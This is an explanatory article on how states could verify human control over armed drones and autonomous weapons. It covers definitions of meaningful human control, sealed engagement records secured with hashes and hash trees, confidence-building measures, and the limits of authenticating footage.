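# Verifying human control over military unmanned systems: recordings, national reports and confidence-building measures

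## What has to be verified, and why is inspecting the weapon not enough?

An unmanned system is a military vehicle or munition with no crew on board. Armed flying systems, or armed drones, have spread quickly since about 2000. By 2024 around 40 countries owned them and around 30 produced or were developing their own (Altmann 2024, *Verification Is Possible*). Typically an operator on the ground watches video from the aircraft, picks the target and gives the command to fire. An onboard computer could make the decision to attack instead, and many governments respond to this concern by saying that a human decides every attack their drones make.

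States have no agreed way to check whether other states keep their unmanned systems under human control. In arms control, verification means checking by agreed means whether a state meets an obligation. No treaty yet sets this obligation, so schemes for verifying human control exist only as proposals. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus, but their November 2026 conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on these weapons, as JURIST reported in *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

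### One attack, step by step

Suppose a drone is circling over a road behind a front line, looking for a mobile rocket launcher. Its sensors first have to detect an object on the road. A person or a machine then has to track the object as it moves, identify it as a launcher rather than a lorry, and rank the launchers if there are several. The next step is to select one vehicle as the target. The last is to engage it by firing a missile, which a seeker in its nose may steer the rest of the way. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) point out in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a working paper for a scholars' group, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), that a machine could perform any of these steps on its own.

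*Filling the Empty Box* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2019) describes five levels of human control, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At the first level, the operator finds the launcher, selects it and starts the attack. At the second, the software marks several vehicles and the operator chooses one. At the third, the software picks the vehicle and a human must approve before anything fires. At the fourth, the software picks the vehicle and fires while a human watches and can abort. At the fifth, the software picks the vehicle and fires according to instructions that someone gave when switching it on, perhaps hours before.

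Military writers usually reduce these five levels to three categories: a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. In the loop, the weapon attacks only targets an operator has selected; on the loop, the operator can monitor the weapon and stop it; out of the loop, nobody intervenes after activation. Levels one and two are clearly in the loop, level four is on it and level five is out of it. Level three is harder to classify, because if the software proposes a single vehicle and the operator presses "approve", it is unclear who selected the target. Gubrud and Altmann raised a similar question about the US definitions of the time. They asked whether the operator must move a cursor over the target's image, or whether saying "Go" is enough when only one group of targets is in view.

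An inspector needs a clear definition to check the facts against, but there is no internationally agreed definition of an autonomous weapon. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) also starts from this lack of agreement. The glossary in the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is still a serviceable starting point because it classifies weapons by what the operator does rather than by how advanced the technology is.

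An autonomous weapon system, in that glossary, is one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition includes weapons with a human on the loop, meaning an operator who can override them. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a given model. The weapon may perform other tasks by itself, such as finding and tracking potential targets, alerting the operator to them, timing the shot and homing in. A remotely operated weapon is an unmanned weapon whose attacks a human commands from a distance. The term describes where the operator is, so the same drone can be both remotely operated and semi-autonomous.

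Militaries have an incentive to move towards the later levels. Altmann names reaction time as probably the strongest motive, because a radio link adds seconds and human deliberation may add minutes. Against an equally capable enemy, that delay can mean losing the target or the drone. A weapon that needs no radio link also keeps working when the enemy jams communications.

### What counts as human control

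*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) traces the dominant phrase in the debate, "meaningful human control", to a 2013 report by the British organisation Article 36. It illustrates what "meaningful" excludes with the example of a person in a closed room who presses a button whenever a light bulb goes on, firing a weapon each time. The person fires every shot but has no meaningful control, because they know nothing about the target or the consequences. At its core, meaningful human control means that whoever decides to attack has enough information, time and authority to make that decision.

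Proposed standards for human control differ in how much they require. Article 36 asked for adequate information about the target area and the weapon's effects, a positive action by a human to start the attack, and accountability for the outcome. In 2014, ICRAC went much further, requiring that a commander have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area", time to deliberate, and a means of rapidly calling off the attack. Horowitz and Scharre object that hardly any weapon since the catapult would meet this standard. Even a thrown rock cannot be recalled, and a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on information from sensors and computers. Their own standard requires informed and conscious decisions, enough information to judge that the attack is lawful, and a weapon whose design and testing, together with the operator's training, make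 control effective. Their objection has force against ICRAC's demand for full awareness. But part of their own standard concerns testing and training, which take place outside the attack, so evidence about a single strike cannot show whether that part was met.

Other accounts do not tie human control to the moment of firing. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) summarises two of them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that a system is under meaningful control when it responds to the relevant human reasons and its results can be traced to a person who understood what it could do. Ekelhof finds that control is spread over the whole targeting cycle. The Dutch government's position, as Amoroso and Tamburrini describe it, lets commanders exercise control at the planning stage. Amoroso and Tamburrini think this may work for a fixed target that planners have studied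 in advance, but that it works badly for a loitering weapon, which searches an area for a long time, because conditions may have changed between the commander switching it on and its attack.

The United States avoids the word "control". Under Defense Department Directive 3000.09, autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) says that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible and that the phrase does not require manual control, only broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for reissuing the directive without resolving this ambiguity. Neither side shows much sign of changing its position. In June 2026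 a Senate committee finished a draft defence bill that would write the US phrase into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. That November, the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) was still urging states to preserve meaningful human control.

The wording of the requirement affects what an inspector has to check. Under ICRAC's standard, an inspector would need to know what the operator saw, how long the operator had and whether the attack could still have been stopped. Under the American or Dutch wording, an order that a commander signed that morning might be enough, and footage of the operator's console would reveal little about compliance. Amoroso and Tamburrini, who call the current requirement little more than an "empty box", would define it by making their first two levels the default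 and negotiating exceptions for particular uses, such as level four for purely defensive systems like Israel's Iron Dome. That would at least give an inspector a level to check against. Altmann's simpler rule is that a responsible and accountable human must control each attack.

### The same aircraft, different software

The same drone can attack either on an operator's command or on its own. Gubrud and Altmann recognized early that if a semi-autonomous weapon can already find, track, identify and rank targets, and control the engagement after a "go" signal, removing the need for that signal may be as simple as flipping a software switch. The US directive provides for weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. An inspector who measured and photographed two such aircraft would find no difference between them, even if one complied with the rule and the other did not.

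Earlier arms control faced this problem less, if at all. Inspectors counted tanks and combat aircraft, which they could identify by sight. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can independently check against objective standards, and nothing comparable exists for AI systems.

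Altmann expects armed forces to reject the obvious method of verification, reading the weapon's software, as much too intrusive. An adversary could learn from targeting code what the weapon recognises and what might fool it. *Arms Control of Unmanned Weapons Systems* (2021), from the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, a NATO-accredited institute, reaches a similar view. It says that states want inspectors to treat their weapons as black boxes, and that examining many systems in depth would soon exhaust the inspectors.

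Even if a state consented to inspection, a more serious problem would remain. Inspectors could read the program and find no autonomous attack mode, but after they leave, a technician could upload a version that has one. An inspection shows only which software the weapon carried that day. Even that may be in doubt if the program contains neural networks, whose behaviour engineers train instead of writing line by line. Methods for interpreting such networks exist, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* describes them as too immature to yield evidence that experts would generally accept. Gubrud and Altmann concluded in 2013 that verifying the absence of an autonomous option in software was "virtually impossible", and Altmann repeated the judgement in 2024.

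Hardware might solve the problem that the upload creates. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers whether devices meant for AI chips in data centres could be adapted to check or enforce compliance with rules inside military systems. If a device only checked compliance, the owner could end the checking and break the commitment at any moment. A device that enforced the rules could constrain the weapon's future behaviour, as a treaty needs, but the paper treats the idea as quite speculative.

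Gubrud and Altmann argue that militarily potent autonomous weapons would need long development and testing under full autonomy, and that large programmes are hard to hide. This is probably true of swarms. The argument is weaker for the single drone over the road, because a state can openly test automatic search, tracking and identification as parts of a permitted semi-autonomous weapon, leaving little to test in secret.

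### The simpler ban that states passed up

A ban on all armed unmanned vehicles, whether controlled by a person or a computer, would avoid most of this difficulty. Inspectors would look for the means of carrying weapons, such as bomb bays, attachment points under the wings or fuselage, and machine guns. Altmann thinks that on-site inspections and the observation of manoeuvres could confirm their absence, much as states did under the now defunct Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. Gubrud and Altmann called such a ban "straightforward to verify" because most of these vehicles have no room for a crew, which makes them easy to tell from piloted ones.

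JAPCC points out that many civilian drones now carry heavy payloads for research or transport, and that owners can sometimes simply remove or replace weapons and software, so an inspection may show only how a drone is configured at that moment. Under a complete ban, anyone converting a civilian drone into a weapon would still have something physical to hide, whereas a change of software mode leaves nothing physical to hide.

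A general ban on armed unmanned vehicles is no longer politically possible because too many countries own armed drones and will not give them up soon. In Altmann's words, "this train has left the station". Autonomous weapons seemed to Altmann a different case in 2024 because armed forces did not yet depend on them, although early models may have attacked in Libya in 2020 and in Ukraine in 2023. Altmann also warned that the chance of a preventive ban might be lost within a few years. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon is now setting deadlines for such a command. This makes a general ban look even less likely and cannot help the prospects of a ban on autonomous weapons alone.

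### "Currently technically unverifiable"

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which advised the US government, wrote in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of its final report, that arms control of AI-enabled weapons is "currently technically unverifiable". It argued that states have no feasible way to show one another whether a given weapon is autonomous. Foreign inspectors would, in its view, need access to the weapon's code at short notice, and states would refuse because the disclosure would endanger the security of their systems.

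The verdict is hard to fault on its own terms, and Altmann largely shares the premise. But inspectors could check whether a human commanded a particular past attack, rather than what the weapon can do. This is after-the-fact verification. In the version Gubrud and Altmann sketched, the state would keep a sealed record of every attack and open it to an international body later. The commission raises a similar idea a few lines after its verdict, suggesting that weapons might produce "authenticatable records of operation", which inspectors could spot-check if they suspected a violation.

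The technical disagreement is therefore narrower than the slogans "unverifiable" and "verification is possible" suggest. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether the rule is worth having. NSCAI had other objections to a global prohibition, which even a perfect record would not resolve. It argued that states could not define the weapons, that Russian and Chinese commitments would probably be empty, and that the burden would fall on countries that obey the law. It also thought that requiring explicit human authorisation for every step of a lethal engagement was neither realistic nor desirable.

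Checking afterwards finds a violation only once an attack has happened. Gubrud and Altmann wanted their treaty to prohibit developing and stockpiling autonomous weapons too, and they acknowledged a significant risk that states would secretly prepare autonomous modes for drones officially under human control. Records of past attacks cannot expose a mode that nobody has yet used. Altmann wants a ban partly because two forces with autonomous weapons could slide into escalation during a crisis, and a hidden mode would matter most in the first hours of a war.

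### Verification and confidence-building

Arms-control treaties pair limits with verification because a state that cheats may gain a decisive advantage over one that complies, and fear of this tempts even honest states to cheat. Verification needs a rule, evidence about whether a state has kept it, and an agreed procedure for judging the evidence. A confidence- and security-building measure (CSBM) is a less demanding step that states agree to take, such as exchanging information or allowing a visit to a base. It makes military forces and intentions easier for other states to understand without limiting them. If a state reports under a CSBM that it owns 200 armed drones, other states learn something, but they have no limit to check the number against, and the report doesn't show who commanded a particular strike.

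Verification and confidence-building overlap in practice. Gubrud and Altmann note that states regularly respect the bans on dumdum bullets and blinding lasers, although those agreements contain no compliance measures. The landmine and cluster-munition treaties add national reports and procedures for investigating suspected violations, and other treaties have permanent organisations with their own inspectors. Even NSCAI, which is strict about verification, thought that pledges to let only humans authorise nuclear weapons could be stabilising although nobody could verify them, since each side would have less reason to build risky automatic systems if it believed the other was not building them. JAPCC recommends voluntary transparency as an interim step until reliable instruments for unmanned weapons exist. Altmann suggests that sealed records could begin as a confidence- and security-building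 measure (CSBM) before any treaty exists, with a trusted intermediary to confirm that a recording is authentic.

Proposed remedies fall into three kinds. States could keep sealed recordings of each attack, which an outside body would later examine for evidence that a human gave the command. They could publish or exchange national reports on which unmanned weapons they own and how their forces control them. Or they could extend regional confidence-building measures to cover unmanned weapons and the people who command them. The main candidate is the Vienna Document, a politically binding agreement among the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) that already provides for exchanges and visits.

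## What would a sealed record of an attack contain?

Gubrud and Altmann outlined the main scheme for after-the-fact verification in 2013, and Altmann restated it with some changes in 2024. The state keeps the record of an attack, and an international treaty organisation holds only a short code computed from it. No one can learn anything about the contents of the record from the code. When the organisation later asks for the record, it uses the code to check that nobody has altered it.

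When ICRAC published the paper, Sauer (2013) called this part of it "a first conceptual sketch" in *ICRAC Working Paper Series launched*. The sketch has developed little since, and many details are still open. Gubrud and Altmann assumed that states would tolerate inspections, extra record-keeping and monitoring devices if the information they had to reveal was tightly limited and the cost was reasonable. In return, a state could show that it had complied and rebut false accusations.

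### What the console and the weapon store

Every attack by a remotely operated weapon would produce an engagement record. One half would come from the control station and contain:

- the video and other data on the operator's screens
- footage from another camera, showing the console and the operator's hands on the controls
- the commands that the console received and sent
- codes that identify the operator and the commander responsible for the attack

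The other half would come from the weapon, which would log when it launched a missile or fired a gun and keep the data its own systems generated.

Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is difficult to prove that a command came from a particular person. A "fire" command looks the same in a log whether a person or a program issued it. An inspector can compare the log with footage from the camera pointed at the controls, which should show a hand moving at the moment the command appears. The identity codes might be stored in physical keys that the operator and the commander would have to guard at all times, and the weapon would not work without them. Someone else can still get hold of a key, so it is better evidence of who is accountable for the attack than of who was at the console.

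The design of the console affects how useful the footage is. Gubrud and Altmann suggest that a treaty could require one unmistakable action to select the target, at least when there are several candidates, and another to start the attack. It might also prohibit control through brain-computer interfaces. These rules would make the recording easier to interpret, because the operator would have to give commands through physical actions that a camera can film.

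In Altmann's version, all this material goes into "black boxes" at the control station and on the weapon, and these boxes stay under national control. Each black box has a glass box alongside it, a recorder that stores only hashes and times. The glass box's hardware and software are public, so the owner can check that it isn't broadcasting the drone's position, and inspectors can check that it stores what it should.

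Neither version of the proposal settles who would build the glass boxes. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* discusses the same problem for security devices on AI chips. One option it describes is for the participating states to design the device together and justify every choice to one another, which makes it harder for anyone to hide a weakness. Another is for two rival blocs to each supply a processor and for the outputs to be compared. Either approach could work for a glass box, whose task is much simpler than supervising AI computations.

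### How a hash seals the record

A hash function takes a file of any size and computes a short code of fixed length. The proposal doesn't name a function, but SHA-256, which is widely used on the internet, would do. Its output for "hello" begins 2cf24dba. Capitalizing the H changes a single bit of the input, but the output then begins 185f8db3. Each full hash is 64 hexadecimal characters, or 32 bytes, whether the input is a five-letter word or a ten-minute video.

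Anyone who has the file can compute its hash in moments. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its hash, other than guessing files and hashing each guess. Finding a doctored video with the same hash as the real one is also impractical. Preparing two versions of a record with matching hashes, so that a state could later choose which to show, would be easier but would still take around 2<sup>128</sup> attempts. At a billion billion attempts a second, that would take about ten trillion years.

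The console's glass box stores the hash of the engagement record together with the time of the attack command. Gubrud and Altmann call this pair a "use of force identifier". (Altmann's restatement also counts the hash and time from the weapon as part of the identifier.)

### One attack by the clock

In this invented attack, the drone from earlier is circling over a road in search of a rocket launcher. The operator selects the launcher at 14:02:20, then waits more than nine minutes while a bus drives past and the commander considers the request. The 2024 version of the scheme would produce the following sequence.

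| Time | What happens | Who holds what |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:05 | The engagement record begins, shortly before the operator selects the launcher. | The state holds the growing record at the control station. |
| 14:11:55.0 | The operator commands the attack. | The console's glass box holds the time of the command. |
| 14:11:56.6 | The missile leaves the drone. | The drone's glass box holds the time of firing and a hash of the drone's data. The state holds the data. |
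| 14:12:05.0 | The record ends, and the console's glass box computes its hash. | The console's glass box holds the use-of-force identifier. |
| 14:12:06.5 | The identifier reaches the drone over the radio link. | Both glass boxes hold the identifier. |
| Three weeks later | Inspectors visit, check both glass boxes and download their contents. | The treaty organisation holds hashes and times. The state still holds all the originals. |
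| Eight months later | The treaty organisation asks for the original record, and the state hands over a copy. | The state and the treaty organisation both hold the record. |
| The next day | The treaty organisation computes the hash of the copy and compares it with the one it downloaded. | No change. |

If the hashes match, the copy is identical to the record that the glass box sealed that afternoon. If somebody has cut the bus out of the copy, the hashes won't match. A mismatch doesn't show what has changed, though, and a faulty disk could cause one just as tampering could, so a state that wanted to prove its innocence would have to keep its files intact.

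The inspectors would also compare the times of the command and the launch. The operator commanded the attack 1.6 seconds before the missile left the drone, so the command could have caused the launch. If the command had come a second after the missile left, it could not have been the cause. This comparison works only if the clocks in the two glass boxes agree to well within 1.6 seconds. The identifier stored on the drone also shows that this drone and this console were in contact around the time of the attack. These checks do not establish that the camera filmed a real attack or that the state recorded all its attacks.

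States would have to register every remotely operated weapon with the treaty organisation, whose inspectors would check that the glass boxes were working and properly installed. Because visits might be infrequent, Altmann proposes that each control station could instead copy the codes to a national server, and the treaty organisation would download them over a secure channel.

The treaty organisation would examine only some attacks. Under the 2013 plan, it would request a record only when there was enough evidence to suspect an illegal autonomous attack. *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (Gubrud, 2014), written with Altmann, added the possibility of a quota of random checks. Altmann now allows for both kinds of check. Random checks only work if the state seals its records before it learns which ones the inspectors will choose. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack,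 Trager and colleagues, 2025) recommends the same order for checking AI computations in data centres.

Storage would cost little. Ten minutes of video at 2 megabits a second takes up 150 megabytes, and its SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes. For 10,000 attacks, the state would have to keep 1.5 terabytes of video, which fits on one ordinary hard disk. The treaty organisation would keep 320 kilobytes of hashes, less than a typical phone photograph. Filming the operator's hands at the same quality would double the amount of video, but the hashes would take up no more space if one hash covered both recordings.

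Storage space is a bigger concern on the weapon itself. Harack and colleagues warn that full logs might not fit on board, particularly on systems that stay out for months or years. They note that keeping the data at military facilities solves this but leaves doubt about whether the stored data are what the machine produced.

### Why the original stays at home for months

Altmann rules out monitoring attacks as they happen because it would be too intrusive, could interfere with military action and would give an enemy ways to obtain information useful in combat. Altmann instead expects a delay of months, though probably not much more than a year. In the example, the footage shows where the drone was circling and what its operator was looking for. Eight months later, the drone and the launcher, if it survived, are elsewhere.

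Some secrets last longer than that. The drone's camera will probably still be in service after a year, and old footage shows how much it can see. Harack and colleagues point out that human examiners would inevitably learn details of a state's operations, personnel and equipment that are unrelated to compliance. They doubt whether states would tolerate this even after years, and note that such long delays might reduce other governments' trust in the system. Ideally, software would examine the record and report only whether the attack complied, without any foreigner seeing the footage. They consider this an extremely difficult technical problem, partly because legal requirements are hard to turn into tests a program can run.

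The codes are less sensitive than the footage, but a thief could still use them to count the attacks from each control station and see when they took place. Each identifier contains the time of an attack, and the treaty organisation would know which console it came from. Gubrud and Altmann wrote that a break-in at the organisation would expose only "strings of gibberish", which is true of the hashes but not of the identifiers. If a state sent the codes in during a war, the enemy would have a good reason to steal them.

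A stream of codes can also show how many devices a state is operating. Harack and colleagues suggest sending data continuously for all devices, or in daily or weekly bundles, and combining the codes from many devices so that their number stays hidden at first. Bundling would work for attack records too, but it would take some care because the treaty organisation needs to know that a particular record was sealed on time.

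### A few seconds that change the order of events

The record in the example continues for ten seconds after the attack command. In their 2013 paper, Gubrud and Altmann defined the record as the data immediately before and including the selection and attack commands. Altmann's 2024 version continues until "shortly after" the attack command. Altmann doesn't explain the change, but the extra seconds might show whether the weapon acknowledged the order, or whether the operator immediately tried to call off the attack.

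They also delay the hash, which the glass box cannot finish until the record is complete. Under the 2013 definition, the record would close at 14:11:55.0. Because SHA-256 can process video as it comes in, the hash would be ready almost at once, and the identifier could follow the attack command over the radio link and arrive before the missile left. Under the 2024 definition, the console is still recording after the missile has left, so the identifier could not arrive before launch.

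The 2013 paper requires the identifier's "issuance" to be time-stamped earlier than the firing. If a glass box running the 2024 version stamped the identifier when it finished the hash, at 14:12:05, a lawful attack would look as though the weapon had fired before the command. The box therefore has to record the time of the command when the operator gives it and add the hash afterwards.

The shorter record would also permit a stricter design, in which the weapon could not fire until its glass box had received the identifier, so every shot would have a sealed record. Neither version includes this requirement, since both send the identifier after the engagement. Armed forces would probably hate a device that could block a shot whenever the radio link failed. The longer record rules the design out, unless the glass box computes one hash at the command and another at the end. The second hash would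 add 32 bytes per attack and keep the benefits of both versions.

### Salts and hash trees

Two standard techniques from cryptography would improve the scheme, although neither is part of Gubrud and Altmann's proposal.

Adding a random value, known as a salt, before hashing protects short records. A plain hash hides a video well because the random noise in the picture makes the file impossible to guess, but it doesn't hide a short piece of data with few possible values. *Selective Disclosure Mechanics*, a guide for software developers from OpenWallet Foundation Labs, gives the example of a person's age: if it lies between 18 and 100, an attacker can hash all 83 possibilities and see which one matches.

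Parts of an engagement record are just as easy to guess. If a glass box hashes the operator's identity number separately, and the enemy has a list of the force's 2,000 drone operators, the enemy can find out who carried out the attack by computing at most 2,000 hashes. If the weapon's log contained only the time of firing to a tenth of a second and which of four missiles it fired, it would have about 3.5 million possible entries for any one day, and a laptop could try them all in seconds.

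To prevent this, the console generates a random value of at least 128 bits, called a salt, attaches it to the data and hashes the two together. The attacker would then have to guess the salt as well as the data. The state keeps the salt secret with the record, never reuses it, and hands it over when the treaty organisation asks for the data, so that inspectors can recalculate the hash. *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Campbell, Yasuda and Fett, 2025) sets out an internet standard that already uses salted hashes to let people reveal chosen parts of a digital credential.

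A hash tree lets a state reveal only part of a record. Gubrud and Altmann say that the state could "selectively reveal verified details" of an attack, but a single hash over the whole record would not allow this, because inspectors need the complete file to check the hash. If the state blacks out one corner of the video to hide the quality of its camera, the hash changes and inspectors cannot tell legitimate secrecy from forgery.

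With a hash tree, the console divides the record into pieces and hashes each one. Suppose the pieces are the screen video (A), the film of the hands (B), the commands (C) and the identities (D). The console joins the hashes of A and B and hashes the result, does the same for C and D, then joins the two new hashes and hashes them. This last hash, called the root, replaces the single hash in the glass box.

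Eight months later the state is willing to reveal only the commands. It gives the inspectors C, the hash of D, and the combined hash of A and B. The inspectors hash C, join the result to the hash of D, and hash the pair. They then join that result to the combined hash of A and B and hash again. If the final hash matches the root they downloaded, C is authentic, and they have confirmed this without seeing the videos or the names. But D contains easily guessed identity numbers, and the inspectors could check guesses against its hash, so each piece needs its own salt.

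Dividing the video into smaller pieces would require little extra data. If the console cut the ten-minute video into 600 one-second pieces, the state could prove that any one of them was authentic by supplying no more than ten other hashes, or 320 bytes. It could then show only the seconds around the attack command. Inspectors would have to decide how much withheld footage to accept, since that footage might show the bus.

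Arms-control researchers have already proposed committing to a complete record first and revealing it in parts later. In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019) propose that a state commit at the outset to a full declaration of its military sites and assets, then disclose the sensitive entries gradually as inspections and diplomacy advance. Their example is the possible denuclearisation of North Korea, where the government might fear that a complete list would serve as a target list. A drone force would have much the same fear about its footage.

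### Weapons that do not come back

The sequence in the example works only if inspectors can reach the glass box on the drone. Loitering munitions and other explosive drones destroy themselves, and anything stored on board, when they hit the target. Altmann proposes that these one-way weapons immediately send their data from before the attack to the control station. The station would store the data and compute both hashes, one for the console's record and one for the weapon's.

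This saves the data but loses much of the cross-check. In the ordinary scheme, two boxes in different places each record their own side of the attack, and inspectors can compare the two records. With a one-way weapon, both hashes come from the same control station, and nobody can later open the weapon to see whether it received the identifier. The weapon's half of the record also ends when the radio link does. Jamming is often strongest close to the target, so the last seconds may be missing even when an operator chose the target properly. A drone that trails a fibre-optic cable would avoid this problem, because jammers cannot interrupt the cable.

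An ordinary drone presents the same problem if the enemy shoots it down on the way home. The console's identifier survives, but any data the drone had not yet transmitted is lost. A force that expected heavy losses might therefore want all its drones to send their data back during the flight, if the radio link had enough capacity. Altmann acknowledges that the rules for self-destructing weapons still need to be worked out.

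### Defences that fire without a command

As an exception, Gubrud and Altmann would allow strictly defensive systems to fire on their own to protect people from incoming missiles or shells when human reactions are too slow. Altmann cites the American Phalanx, a close-in defence system with an automatic mode, as an example. Under the 2013 conditions, such a system would have to defend a vehicle or place with people in it, an accountable human would have to supervise it, and it could never attack people on its own. If there was time for a human to decide, it would have to hold its fire for as long as was safe.

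Gubrud and Altmann also want technical safeguards for defences that can fire automatically. A use-of-force identifier contains the time of the attack command, but a system in automatic mode fires without such a command. Its record would have to document something else, such as who switched on the automatic mode and when, who was supervising, and what the sensors detected before the system fired.

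The timing would be especially useful for judging whether the defence system should have waited for its supervisor. If the system detected a missile six kilometres away, travelling at 300 metres a second, it would have 20 seconds before impact. Firing after one second, without giving the supervisor a chance to decide, would be evidence that it had broken the rule about waiting. Firing at once would be easy to justify if it first detected the missile 600 metres away, two seconds from impact. Inspectors could tell these cases apart only if the record included the sensor data, which armed forces would be reluctant to show anyone. In 2024 Altmann still listed the inclusion of close-in defences among the questions that needed investigation.

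### No prototype so far

No prototype or detailed engineering design of the scheme is publicly known. Altmann wrote in 2024 that glass boxes, algorithms and the link to the treaty organisation still needed development and testing. iPRAW's *Verifying LAWS Regulation* (2019), a short overview for policymakers from an international expert panel, expressly did not present a verification regime. The technology has probably not held the idea back. Harack and colleagues find nothing speculative in it and expect that it would need only minor changes to how data flow through military systems.

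Later designs that sound similar often seal something different. *AI Verification*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes hashing the weapon's software so that inspectors can tell whether a technician or anyone else has changed it since their last visit. The hash contains no evidence about who ordered an attack. In *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a chip on the drone checks a set of rules before each manoeuvre and returns a record of its verdicts once the drone is back in contact. The rules include the commander's intent, written down in advance. The records would show an inspector which rules the chip had applied, but the drone might have attacked without anyone giving a command at the time.

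*A-Tag* (2026) presents the closest working component, a system unrelated to weapons. It hashes a file and signs the hash with a key held in secure hardware, but only after checking that a live human is present. An ordinary digital signature cannot show that a human was present, because software can trigger the signing by itself. At a drone console, such a check could support the film of the operator's hands. It would not replace the identity keys, because A-Tag is designed to confirm that somebody is there without establishing who.

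Altmann plans to begin with simulations by computer scientists and engineers, including a systematic study of how states might cheat. Hardware trials would come later and would need governments to take part. Altmann's plan follows examples from nuclear disarmament, where the United Kingdom and Norway, for example, have worked together on verification methods before any treaty required them.

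## How could an inspector know that the records are true and complete?

Altmann's study of cheating would have to start from the limits of a matching hash, which shows only that nobody has altered the record since the glass box sealed it. An inspector can't learn from the hash alone whether the record belongs to the attack in question, whether it was true when the box sealed it, or whether the state made other attacks that it never recorded. Other parts of the scheme help answer these questions, but they help least with unrecorded attacks.

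### Matching a record to an attack

Suppose villagers report that a missile hit a bus at about ten past two. The treaty organisation searches its identifiers for an attack command at around that time and asks the state for the record sealed with that identifier. The state can't hand over an innocent record of another attack, because that record has a different hash. The copy of the identifier in the drone's glass box links the command to a particular drone, provided the box is still in the drone for which the state registered it. This is good evidence if the drone returns.

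It is weaker if several drones attacked along the same road in the same minute. An identifier contains a time but no position, so the inspector has to work out from the footage which strike it shows. In the invented attack on the rocket launcher, the footage stops too early for that. It ends about eight seconds after the missile leaves the drone, so if the missile needs 15 seconds to reach the road, the inspector never sees what it hit. Recording until after the impact would solve this, but it would also show a foreign body how well the state's missiles work.

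### False footage with a valid seal

A glass box seals whatever data it receives, so if the video was false when it arrived, the hash will still match the false version months later.

Nuclear inspectors also need to know whether they can trust the video from their surveillance cameras. In *Authentication Approaches for Standoff Video Surveillance*, a 2014 paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, Baldwin, Sickafoose and colleagues define authentication as confirming that a video comes from the expected source, at the expected time, and has not been modified. They illustrate the problem with the film *Ocean's Eleven*, in which thieves get into a casino vault while the guards watch a recording instead of the live feed.

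The sealed-record scheme offers some protection against forgery because the parts of each record have to agree. The film of the operator's hands has to match the command log, and the video on the operator's screen should match the data stored on the drone. The console's glass box also computes its hash seconds after the attack command, so a forger could not spend the following months improving the footage. The forger would need to have a false record ready beforehand or use software that generates one as fast as a camera films.

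Synthetic video weakens that protection. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan et al., 2026), finds that photorealistic fakes are becoming easier to produce and harder to distinguish from real footage, and that AI is moving towards generating realistic video of people in real time. An inspector therefore cannot rely on looking closely at a recording to tell whether it is real.

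Camera makers address this problem by having the camera hash each picture and sign the hash with a secret key. Anyone can then check which device made the file and whether it has changed since. The main standard, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), attaches a signed history to each file. Canon (2026) announced in May that it was introducing such a system for news organisations, with trusted timestamps, on two of its professional cameras.

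Nikon released its picture-signing feature for the Z6 III camera on 27 August 2025 and confirmed a flaw on 4 September. Adam Horshack, the photographer who discovered the flaw, later got his camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. Nikon suspended the service and revoked every certificate it had issued. But as PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains, cameras that stayed offline could go on signing, and the usual checking tools still accepted their pictures because they did not check for revoked certificates by default. A treaty organisation would face a worse problem if someone found a flaw in a glass box after two years of war, because inspectors would hold thousands of identifiers from it and would need an agreed rule for deciding which still counted.

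A valid signature identifies only the device that signed the recording. *Semantic Non-Assembly* (2026) proposes a way to authenticate media from registered devices, but acknowledges that staged content from an unmodified camera would pass the check. Young and colleagues warn that valid provenance data do not prove that the content is true, and that viewers must still decide whether to trust the signer.

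Young and colleagues' most awkward finding for arms control is that whoever administers an ordinary computer can replace any program on it, and that little stops an unauthorised program from using the signing key. They therefore put most confidence in signing in data centres, where the administrators have good reason to run the service honestly, whereas a drone console is administered by the state under inspection. They conclude that offline cameras cannot give high-confidence results without a secure enclave, a protected part of the hardware that shields code and keys from the rest of the machine. They also expect the most capable attackers, such as states, to be able to defeat signatures, watermarks and fingerprinting.

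That is a serious warning, but it concerns pictures of unknown origin circulating online. The inspector's task is easier in one respect, because a treaty organisation would know in advance which camera should have made each recording and could examine that camera.

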